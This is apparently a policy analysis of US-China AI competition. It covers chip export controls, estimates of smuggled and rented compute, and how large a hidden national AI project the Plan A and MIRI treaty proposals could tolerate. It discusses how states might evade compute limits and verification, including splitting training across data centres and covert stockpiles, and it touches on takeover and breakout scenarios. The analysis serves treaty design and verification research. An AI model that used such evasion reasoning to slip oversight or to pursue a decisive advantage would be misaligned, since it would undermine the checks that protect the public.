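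Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argues that even instant coding can only double a team's output if other work is a strict bottleneck and takes half of the team's time. AI that codes ten times as fast would multiply it by about 1.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

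How large a covert project the leader can ignore depends on whether AI labour can replace most experiments, which is disputed. If research still requires experiments that use many chips, a small hidden project cannot accelerate far, however good its AI researchers are, and a leader that monitors large sites is fairly safe. If AI labour can replace most experiments, a project with few chips could speed up enough to overtake a halted leader, and the size of a hidden data centre would be a poor guide to the danger.

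### What a longer lead would buy

IFP recommends extending the American lead to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated research. Some of its proposals would slow China down, such as stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, action against distillation, and better protection for model weights. Others would help American companies grow by ensuring they have enough electricity and can build data centres.

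These two approaches gain different kinds of time. Suppose the leader is 12 months from a dangerous level of capability and the follower is 18 months away. Each policy below adds three months to the lead.

| Policy | Leader can reach the level in | Follower reaches it in | Longest the leader can wait and still be first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Slow the follower | 12 months | 21 months | 21 months |
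| Speed up the leader | 9 months | 18 months | 18 months |

Slowing the follower postpones the date by which somebody will reach the dangerous level, but speeding up the leader does not. A faster leader can study more advanced systems for longer before the follower reaches that level, which may help safety research, but society as a whole gets no more time to prepare.

In either case the leader has to choose to wait, and it may use its lead to go faster instead. IFP proposes a way to slow down, which it calls pacing. The government would identify the most dangerous kinds of automated research and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and compute into safety work or useful applications. But IFP says AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today, and IFP's case for a longer lead does not depend on companies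 agreeing to pause.

Many people who would have to slow down want governments to act together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. The signatories included chief scientists and company founders, according to Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI.

A leader that uses part of its lead for safety research also has less time left to detect and respond to cheating on a later pause. Suppose it has a nine-month lead over a follower that copies nothing and keeps a steady pace. If the leader halts for six months of safety research while the follower continues, three months of the lead remain. If the two then sign a pause, a two-month response delay would leave inspectors one month to find a covert project. Inspectors would have had seven months if the two had signed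 the pause before the leader halted.

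## Chip export controls: keeping a margin against covert gains

Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI research by restricting exports of advanced chips. If the restrictions work, China has less compute for its own research and less that it could hide, so the United States can tolerate more undetected cheating. How much they help depends on how many chips reach China anyway, and on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which takes fewer chips.

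### Four years of changing rules

In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, which implied that a lead could be big enough. The new aim set no upper limit on the lead.

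The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules that October. The rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. Exporters needed a licence to sell China any chip that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that were just as powerful but had slower connections.

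BIS dropped the connection test a year later, in a revision that took effect on 17 November 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS wanted to close loopholes in the first rules. Since then, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have also needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China.

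Policy then changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to most of the world and covers the weights of closed models |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The administration lifts the H20 restriction |
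| 8 December 2025 | The administration announces that it will approve sales of the much stronger H200 |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS sets conditions for H200 sales, including a cap on volume |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies |

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of each product to China to half the number shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment, and applicants must list any remote users from China and seven other places. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers. China could therefore buy up to 850,000. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but computes at the same speed, so this is about 850,000 H100-equivalents.

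Most of these chips had not reached mainland China by late November. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. According to IFP, Chinese regulators had earlier banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. The Hong Kong stockpile makes China's catch-up time harder for American officials to estimate, since Beijing could release it at any time.

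### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did this through a subsidiary in Singapore.

BIS (2026) said the new rule would prevent companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, and ByteDance's chips in Norway would provide about six times as much. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain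 a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

A company could try to stay under the threshold by spreading its work over many data centres, but it would need more than 130 to assemble 100,000 H100-equivalents. The rule adds together sites that share work over a network, so a large training run split this way would still exceed the limit.

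Supplies had begun to tighten before the rule came out. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had set its overseas partners a quota of 51 percent for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. In 2024, smuggled chips had cost little more than legal ones.

### Why scarcity increases tolerance

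A shortage of chips slows the follower's own research, so it needs longer to catch a halted leader.

Chip scarcity also limits the size of a covert project. Suppose a state could divert a tenth of its chips without inspectors noticing. A state with 8 million H100-equivalents could hide a project using 800,000, while a state with 2 million could hide one using only 200,000. The diversion would also hurt the second state more, because its companies would have fewer chips left for paying customers.

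During a pause, the leader's own chips do no research that would extend its lead, so a rival's covert project only has to be large enough to reach a fixed target. A tenfold advantage in compute helps the leader once it resumes research, but does not by itself make a hidden project of 200,000 chips harmless.

### How many chips smugglers have delivered

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) made the first widely cited estimate of chip smuggling into China. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the median, smuggling supplied 10 percent of the training compute that China acquired that year, but the range ran from 1 to 40 percent. Their evidence included reports by six news outlets and 132 online listings for restricted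 chips in China, which together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it started with alleged diversions of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for doubtful allegations, and assumed that investigators discover about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the chips each sold, which gave 700,000. The table compares its combined estimate with two others, converted to the same unit. Aqib Zakaria made the middle one for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

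| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between the estimates is less reassuring because both later ones borrowed from the CNAS model. Epoch AI also had no direct evidence for its detection rate and based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

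Customs records offer an independent check on one smuggling route. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records to trace other chips to universities. Both studies came out in September 2026, long after most of the shipments. A similar delay in discovering a covert project could use up most of the time a leader has to respond.

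Nvidia carried out something like an inspection of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown that they went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did. Even so, Nvidia's visits left enough chips unaccounted for to supply a substantial covert project.

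### Smuggled chips and the American advantage

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI separately counted chip imports and found that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States, which would be about 16 million of that total. China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories.

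The next table adds smuggled chips to that figure. The last column is for the earlier example of a follower 12 points behind a halted leader, assuming that the follower's own research adds 0.4 points a month with the median number of smuggled chips and that diffusion adds 1.6 points a month at first.

| Smuggled chips, H100-equivalents | China's total | American advantage | Follower's catch-up time |
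|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 13 times | 13.4 months |
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 11 times | 12.7 months |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 9 times | 12.1 months |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 6 times | 10.9 months |

In this example, the leader loses a little over a month under the median estimate of smuggling and only two and a half months under the highest. A state with a ten-month response window could accept either loss, but a near-peer with a one-month window could not. The loss is small because this follower gets most of its progress from copying. If it copied nothing, the median number of smuggled chips would cut its catch-up time from 12 months to less than 10.

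These totals leave out rented chips. Grunewald (November 2026) judged in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI compute.

Smuggled chips matter more if the two states sign an agreement, because no honest sales record shows where they are. Low and high estimates of their number differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so American inspectors could not tell whether China had left enough chips out of its declaration to run a very large covert project. Wiesner faced the same difficulty with estimates of past nuclear production. Legal sales would give China more compute but leave a better record of it.

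Chips that report their location could reduce this uncertainty. Grunewald and Fist recommended requiring location reporting from buyers outside the United States, and Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers are increasingly interested in the idea. The requirement would not cover chips already in China that lack the feature.

### What Chinese factories can add

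Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Because each chip is relatively weak, the 2026 output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep a chip working. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled.

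Controls on memory and chip-making equipment do as much as controls on finished chips to keep China short of compute. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China could produce for it, Huawei's output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The shortage would also make a leader's response window shrink more slowly during a pause. Gan assumes fourfold growth a year, but Huawei's 2026 output would add only about 47 percent to China's stock. With the full 850,000 H200s and as much smuggling as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the stock would slightly more than double.

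| Growth of the follower's compute during the first year of a pause | Catch-up time after that year |
|---|---|
| Huawei's chips only | 10.9 months |
| Huawei's chips, H200 imports and smuggling | 9.8 months |
| Fourfold, as in Gan's model | 8.2 months |

These figures use the 12-point example again and leave out other Chinese chipmakers. By this estimate, a year of permitted sales and smuggling together could shorten the leader's window by about a month. The H200 sales account for most of that, since 850,000 chips is almost twice the number smuggled in 2025. A change in American policy can therefore shorten the window more than smuggling does.

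*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, projected a larger effect, with full H200 sales raising China's processing power by more than 250 percent over the level forecast for 2026. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is higher than that baseline allows, and by Epoch's figures the same sales would roughly double what Huawei supplies.

### Copied ideas and stolen models

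Export controls do much less to stop China from copying American advances. An engineer can learn a method from a published paper or a former colleague without importing anything. Distillation requires compute, but much less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

Theft is an even harder problem, because a covert project that stole the leader's weights would close the capability gap as soon as it had copied the files. A chip shortage would limit how many copies it could run and how quickly it could improve the model, but would not stop it from catching up. The Diffusion Rule covered closed weights, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains, but BIS removed that provision in the November 2026 rule. The removal probably makes little difference to theft, which bypasses export licensing.

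Kimi K3 shows how the two routes combine. In the Council on Foreign Relations' July 2026 interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, CFR's Chris McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand. The White House had also accused Moonshot of distillation. McGuire argues that distillation replaces only part of the training process, so the United States should make the rest as difficult as possible by denying China compute. He says China has kept up by becoming more dependent on American technology.

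The experience of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, is some evidence that a shortage of good chips slows research. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, DeepSeek's next model was late because the company had tried to train it on Huawei chips. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as xAI's huge American data centre, Colossus 2, had in March 2026. Neither finding shows how many months DeepSeek lost or would gain, which we would need to know to estimate tolerance of cheating.

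### Anthropic's case for a lead of one to two years

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) makes the most ambitious claim for the controls. It argues that the United States could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping smuggling, restricting chip rentals abroad, tightening controls on chip-making equipment and preventing distillation. It says China could be nearly level by 2028 if the United States does nothing. It also says that China is most likely to cooperate on safety when the American lead is large, because the lead gives Washington more influence.

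Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and would benefit commercially from measures that hold them back. It has also condemned them for copying American models. Its evidence still deserves consideration, and some of it comes from others. One study it cites puts the American advantage in compute at about 11 times if Washington tightens the restrictions, which is consistent with the table of smuggled chips. But the paper includes no calculation for the 12 to 24 months.

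The 12-point example allows a rough check. This time the leader keeps gaining 2 points a month, and the follower starts six months behind. The table shows the lead after two years if the United States reduces China's chip supply, China's copying, or both. It uses Gan's assumption that a follower with a quarter of the chips does half as much research of its own.

| Policy | Lead if 80% of Chinese progress was copied | Lead if 50% was copied |
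|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Chips cut to a quarter | 6.7 months | 8.6 months |
| Copying halved | 10.8 months | 9.8 months |
| Chips cut to a quarter and copying halved | 12.0 months | 13.6 months |
| Chips cut to a quarter and copying cut by three quarters | 17.6 months | 17.8 months |

Chip controls alone produce a lead of well under a year, because the further the follower falls behind, the more it can copy. With severe cuts to both chips and copying, the lead reaches the lower half of Anthropic's range. A lead of 24 months would require the United States to stop almost all copying. The example may be too pessimistic, since it treats chips and copying as separate, and Anthropic points out that distillation itself needs a minimum of compute. Anthropic also expects the American advantage to compound as AI does more of the research.

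The claim about cooperation has weaker support. A longer lead would make the United States more tolerant of Chinese cheating, and it might relieve the pressure on American companies to skip safety tests. But an agreement also needs China's consent. Anthropic treats American leverage as a reason for China to cooperate, but doesn't consider why a trailing state might refuse a freeze, as the Soviet Union did in 1961.

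### The case against relying on controls

Critics say that controls encourage China to build its own industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, after the H20 restrictions interrupted Nvidia's sales. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that restricting third countries as well could push them towards a rival set of technologies led by China. TechCentral reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* there was "no need to worry" about American restrictions because Huawei could connect many weaker chips to match its competitors.

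So far the effect on production looks small. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. IFP adds that selling China more American chips would do little to hold Huawei back, because Huawei already cannot meet demand and Beijing can reserve part of the market for it. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s supports the point about reserving the market. The long-term risk is harder to dismiss, because if China made all its own chips, Washington would have no sales to restrict and no sales records to check.

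Controls also have value in negotiations, and the United States has traded some of them for minerals. In November 2025 BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that China agreed in return to suspend new controls on rare earths, metals used in many high-technology products. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a similar reason for resuming Nvidia's sales to China, according to SemiAnalysis. A government that needs the controls to make undetected cheating tolerable cannot also offer to lift them in exchange for China's signature. If it does lift them, it needs stricter inspection to be equally safe.

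Beijing may doubt an agreement for the same reason. If controls continue during a pause, China has to accept a freeze while it is behind and a chip shortage that keeps it behind afterwards. Under Sullivan's formula, China has no reason to expect that the United States will ever consider its lead large enough. A Chinese government that concluded this might sign only if the agreement also limited American chips, or might use the pause to build up its own chip supply.

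The last objection is that the controls have not stopped China from narrowing the gap. When K3.1 Pro came out, four years after the first rules, it was less than two months behind the best American model on one general index. McGuire still argued for keeping the controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, on the grounds that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. Nobody knows how close China would be without the controls, and there has been so much smuggling and renting of chips that the United States has never tested a strict version.

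The November 2026 rule could provide such a test once its deadline for existing data centres passes in February 2027. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips and their models fall further behind, the case for controls will be stronger. But the result would be hard to interpret if Beijing meanwhile let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which could replace much of the lost compute.

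## Two treaty proposals: the hidden project each could tolerate

Export controls can reduce the number of chips a rival could hide, but no agreement between the United States and China could be relied on to find them all. Two detailed proposals deal with the hidden chips in opposite ways. Plan A (July 2026) would let companies keep developing AI in inspected data centres, so that they stay ahead of any covert project. The other proposal (November 2025) would stop all work on more capable AI, so even a small, slow covert project could eventually overtake everyone else.

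### Inspected development under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a year-by-year scenario, which the group recommends but does not forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the agreement, *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design or manufacture them. They then locate all existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote small parts of the scenario, but the opinions in the post are only his own.

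Development speeds up again in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when their AIs are about as good as the best human experts, and use them for safety research. Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Agreements break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Chips and algorithms improve, so dangerous training gets easier to hide. And if either country has kept a covert project, that project continues the whole time.

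### How many chips could be missing

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and sales records would help trace chips held elsewhere. He reports that a project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

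The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in the discussion of the project's *Plan A*, estimates how much compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that both the Chinese diversion and the American enforcement are competent. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which one of the plan's authors says does not yet account for detection.

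The scenario itself uses a smaller number. The AI Futures Project told readers who asked that the scenario's covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The table converts all the estimates to the same total, including one from Rodriguez and Cox, who wrote in a summary of an interview about the plan that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

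| Estimate of the compute outside inspection | Share of world total | H100-equivalents, if the total is 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Supplement, median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Supplement, 80% range | 0.1% to 1.4% | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| Outside large data centres (Rodriguez and Cox) | 1% | 2 million |
| Not located (Astral Codex Ten) | 1.5% | 3 million |

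The 98.5 percent figure lies just beyond the pessimistic end of the supplement's range, and the covert project in the scenario is a sixth of the size that figure would allow. The difference greatly affects how long a covert project would take.

Finding 98.5 percent of the chips would also improve on what is possible today without government access. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that outsiders can use public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the others, but about a million, or 5 percent of the total, would remain unaccounted for. Governments also have customs records and spies, and Plan A would add inspectors.

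### Why the covert project would be slow

In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, when companies racing at full speed would have been about a year from superintelligence, yet the covert project seems to need until about 2044. One puzzled reader asked why the remaining year of work would take the project more than a decade, especially if the inspected companies publish their research.

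The AI Futures Project answered that compute drives progress, and the covert project has very little of it. Its best guess is that a project with ten times less research compute would go through the period of rapid AI progress six times more slowly, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If each further tenfold cut has the same effect, then

slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ of the compute ratio).

A 14-fold slowdown corresponds to about 30 times less compute. The team expects a covert project to fall short of a leading laboratory's compute before the deal by about the same factor. The ratio of the world's chips to the hidden ones is much larger, at 400 to 1, but about half the world's chips do other work and several companies share the rest, so the right comparison is with one leading company.

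The next table shows how long a covert project would take to do one year of a leading company's work. The figures are based on the assumption that a project with 500,000 chips has one-thirtieth of the company's compute. The first row also uses Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research.

| Effect of ten times less compute | 500,000 hidden | 1.5 million hidden | 3 million hidden |
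|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times slower (Gan) | 5.5 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 3.5 times slower | 6.4 years | 3.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 6 times slower | 14 years | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 8 times slower | 22 years | 8 years | 4.3 years |

At the central estimate, the scenario's project would take more than a decade, as claimed. But Alexander makes that claim about a project with the full 1.5 percent of chips, which by this rough method would not take that long even at the most favourable slowdown. Plan A needs ten years, from 2030 to 2040, so a covert project that took six years would finish during the pause.

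The table leaves out detection, which would help. The team estimates about a 10 percent chance that a covert project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal has dissolved or seriously weakened by then. It says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and its uncertainty is substantial.

Theft of an inspected model's weights would invalidate the calculation, because the covert project would then start from the legal frontier. In the scenario, both governments are confident by January 2030 that they can prevent such theft, and only then do they let companies resume building larger models. The AI Futures Project lists as an open question whether anyone could tell that early that theft was preventable, and says the pause could continue until the governments were confident.

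### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the halt, but every country would have to take part. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up after only six months. If China paused too, somebody else might still catch up after perhaps a couple of years.

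The agreement sets limits on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

Owners also may not keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

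The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit cautiously because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms will make a model trained at the limit more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. *How to Catch a GPU* also lists a post-training limit of 10²³ operations, which would address improvements like the one Moonshot made between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

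The cluster limit supports the training limit by making a banned training run slow on an unmonitored cluster. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks but need four years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with the largest legal unmonitored cluster would therefore have to run the cluster for years to break the ban. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters and to a ban at 10²⁷ operations, the level in two other proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* surveys.

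| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 500,000 | 1 hour | 7 weeks |

A covert project the size of the one in Plan A would exceed MIRI's limit in about an hour. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP instead, a cluster would need 16,000 chips to exceed it in four years, a thousand times as many as under MIRI's limit. Wiesner found the same relationship in missile treaties, where a lower ceiling needs better inspection. But a higher ceiling for AI would let companies legally train much more capable models.

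### Why the halt includes a ban on research

These limits would become inadequate over time even with a perfect count of chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a 16-chip cluster would soon be able to do what the treaty was meant to prevent.

| Years after signing | Operations needed for what took 10²⁴ at signing | Time on 16 H100s | Cluster limit that would keep the time at four years |
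|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks | Less than one chip |

Within three years, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore propose banning research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect, but allowing work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

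They also worry about sudden advances. One study they cite estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of that size would shorten the four-year run on 16 chips to less than seven months. Governments might have no warning of such a breakthrough, whereas steady progress would give them time to tighten the limits.

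Inspectors would enforce the research ban partly by watching people. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so governments could interview them, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence on their work. Developers of models in the monitored range could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one of those models would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

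### A moving frontier and a frozen one

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth hunting for even if new production will soon dwarf them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only on their share of the total. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100-equivalents, was about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world total grew to 200 million H100-equivalents, that share would fall to 0.3 percent without anyone finding a single smuggled chip.

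Whether the share or the number of hidden chips matters depends on what the inspected companies do. The next table assumes 500,000 hidden chips. Under Plan A, half of the 200 million inspected chips do research, and the inspected stock grows by 50 percent a year, an invented rate. Under the halt, the inspected stock stays constant and does no research on more capable AI.

| Years after signing | Plan A: inspected research chips per hidden chip | Halt: inspected chips per hidden chip | Halt: inspected research chips per hidden chip |
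|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 400 | 0 |
| 10 | 12,000 | 400 | 0 |

Under the halt, the inspected companies' 400-to-1 advantage in chips doesn't keep them ahead, because they aren't using those chips to advance frontier AI. To overtake them, the hidden project only has to pass the level at which they stopped.

Suppose the hidden project starts six months of full-speed progress behind the frontier and takes 14 years to make one year of that progress. If the frontier is frozen, the project passes it after seven years, much longer than the 12 months in Gan's model, where the cheater uses a whole country's research programme. If the governments instead let inspected companies make one year's progress every five years, the hidden project is 17 months behind after seven years.

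This changes what the near-peer argument implies. If two states are level when they sign a halt, a covert project passes the frozen frontier with its first discovery, although it needs seven years to get six months ahead. Under Plan A, the same project would be 11 months behind after seven years. Two equal states could both tolerate such a project under Plan A because their safety would depend on the inspected companies' lead over any hidden project rather than on one state's lead over the other.

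The AI Futures Project made a similar comparison when a reader suggested dismantling the chip industry as part of a halt. It thought a covert project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a large one under a halt. In its example, negotiations over restarting AI development are still under way in 2040, and the covert project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from fully automating AI research. The AI Futures Project added that its models did not clearly favour either plan.

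The reader replied that if a covert project invented a smarter AI in a world without advanced chips and robots, the project would have to build factories before it could threaten anyone, and other countries would notice. Under Plan A, the reader said, the project might take over part of a huge existing stock of chips and robots. The reader also put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70 percent, and expected the other power to bomb it.

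Dismantling would also slow an open breakout. The reader thought countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. Scher and colleagues similarly say it might take a decade or more. They nevertheless chose to preserve existing chips so that people could keep using current AI, and to rely on verification and enforcement to stop a breakout. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the violator's project.

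If a rival cheats, a state can protect itself less by resuming its own research under MIRI's plan than under Gan's. In Gan's proposal, the leading state responds to cheating by restarting its laboratories, but Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built by any country could kill everyone. They acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

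### What shared research gives away

Plan A's moving frontier helps only if the hidden project cannot copy most of the progress. Yet Plan A recommends what it calls total research transparency. As a METR researcher explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence, anyone could see almost everything that an AI company's researchers see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay secret.

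The researcher likes the idea because outsiders could check directly whether a company was following the rules. METR now has to justify each request for information, and companies can redact their answers. Researchers at rival companies have the expertise and a motive to find violations, and could expose them in real time.

Researchers on a covert project would read the same publications. The team very roughly estimates that 67 percent of new algorithms would leak to covert projects under total transparency, 47 percent if auditors released only edited reports, and 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. The team accepts the leakage because it worries more about badly designed regulation than about covert projects.

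To limit the damage, Plan A is designed so that progress comes mainly from adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy. The next table shows why this would help, giving the gap after seven years in the earlier example, where the hidden project starts six months behind and inspected companies make a year's progress every five years.

| Share of inspected progress that comes from algorithms | 67% leaks | 47% leaks | 14% leaks |
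|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| Half | 11 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| All | 5.5 months | 9 months | 14 months |

If all the progress came from algorithms and two thirds of it leaked, the hidden project would catch up very slowly. It would still be 5.5 months behind after seven years, whereas under a freeze it would have caught up by then.

Regulators would therefore have to slow algorithmic progress while allowing more chips, and some readers doubt that they could. One imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its models subtly smarter. Other companies would copy the technique before American officials had raised the matter with their Indian counterparts, and no president would risk a crisis over it. This reader thought that regulation could at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress, and that governments would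 be better at controlling chips and factories.

The AI Futures Project also expected transparency itself to discourage research, because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors see at once. A podcast host objected that the freedom to publish attracts good researchers. According to a reader who was involved in the podcast, one of the plan's authors found this persuasive and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

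The METR researcher writes that the United States would also have to give up "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead" over China, and that limits on compute would probably shrink its advantage in chips. Partly for this reason, the researcher expects governments to settle for a weaker system based on outside auditors.

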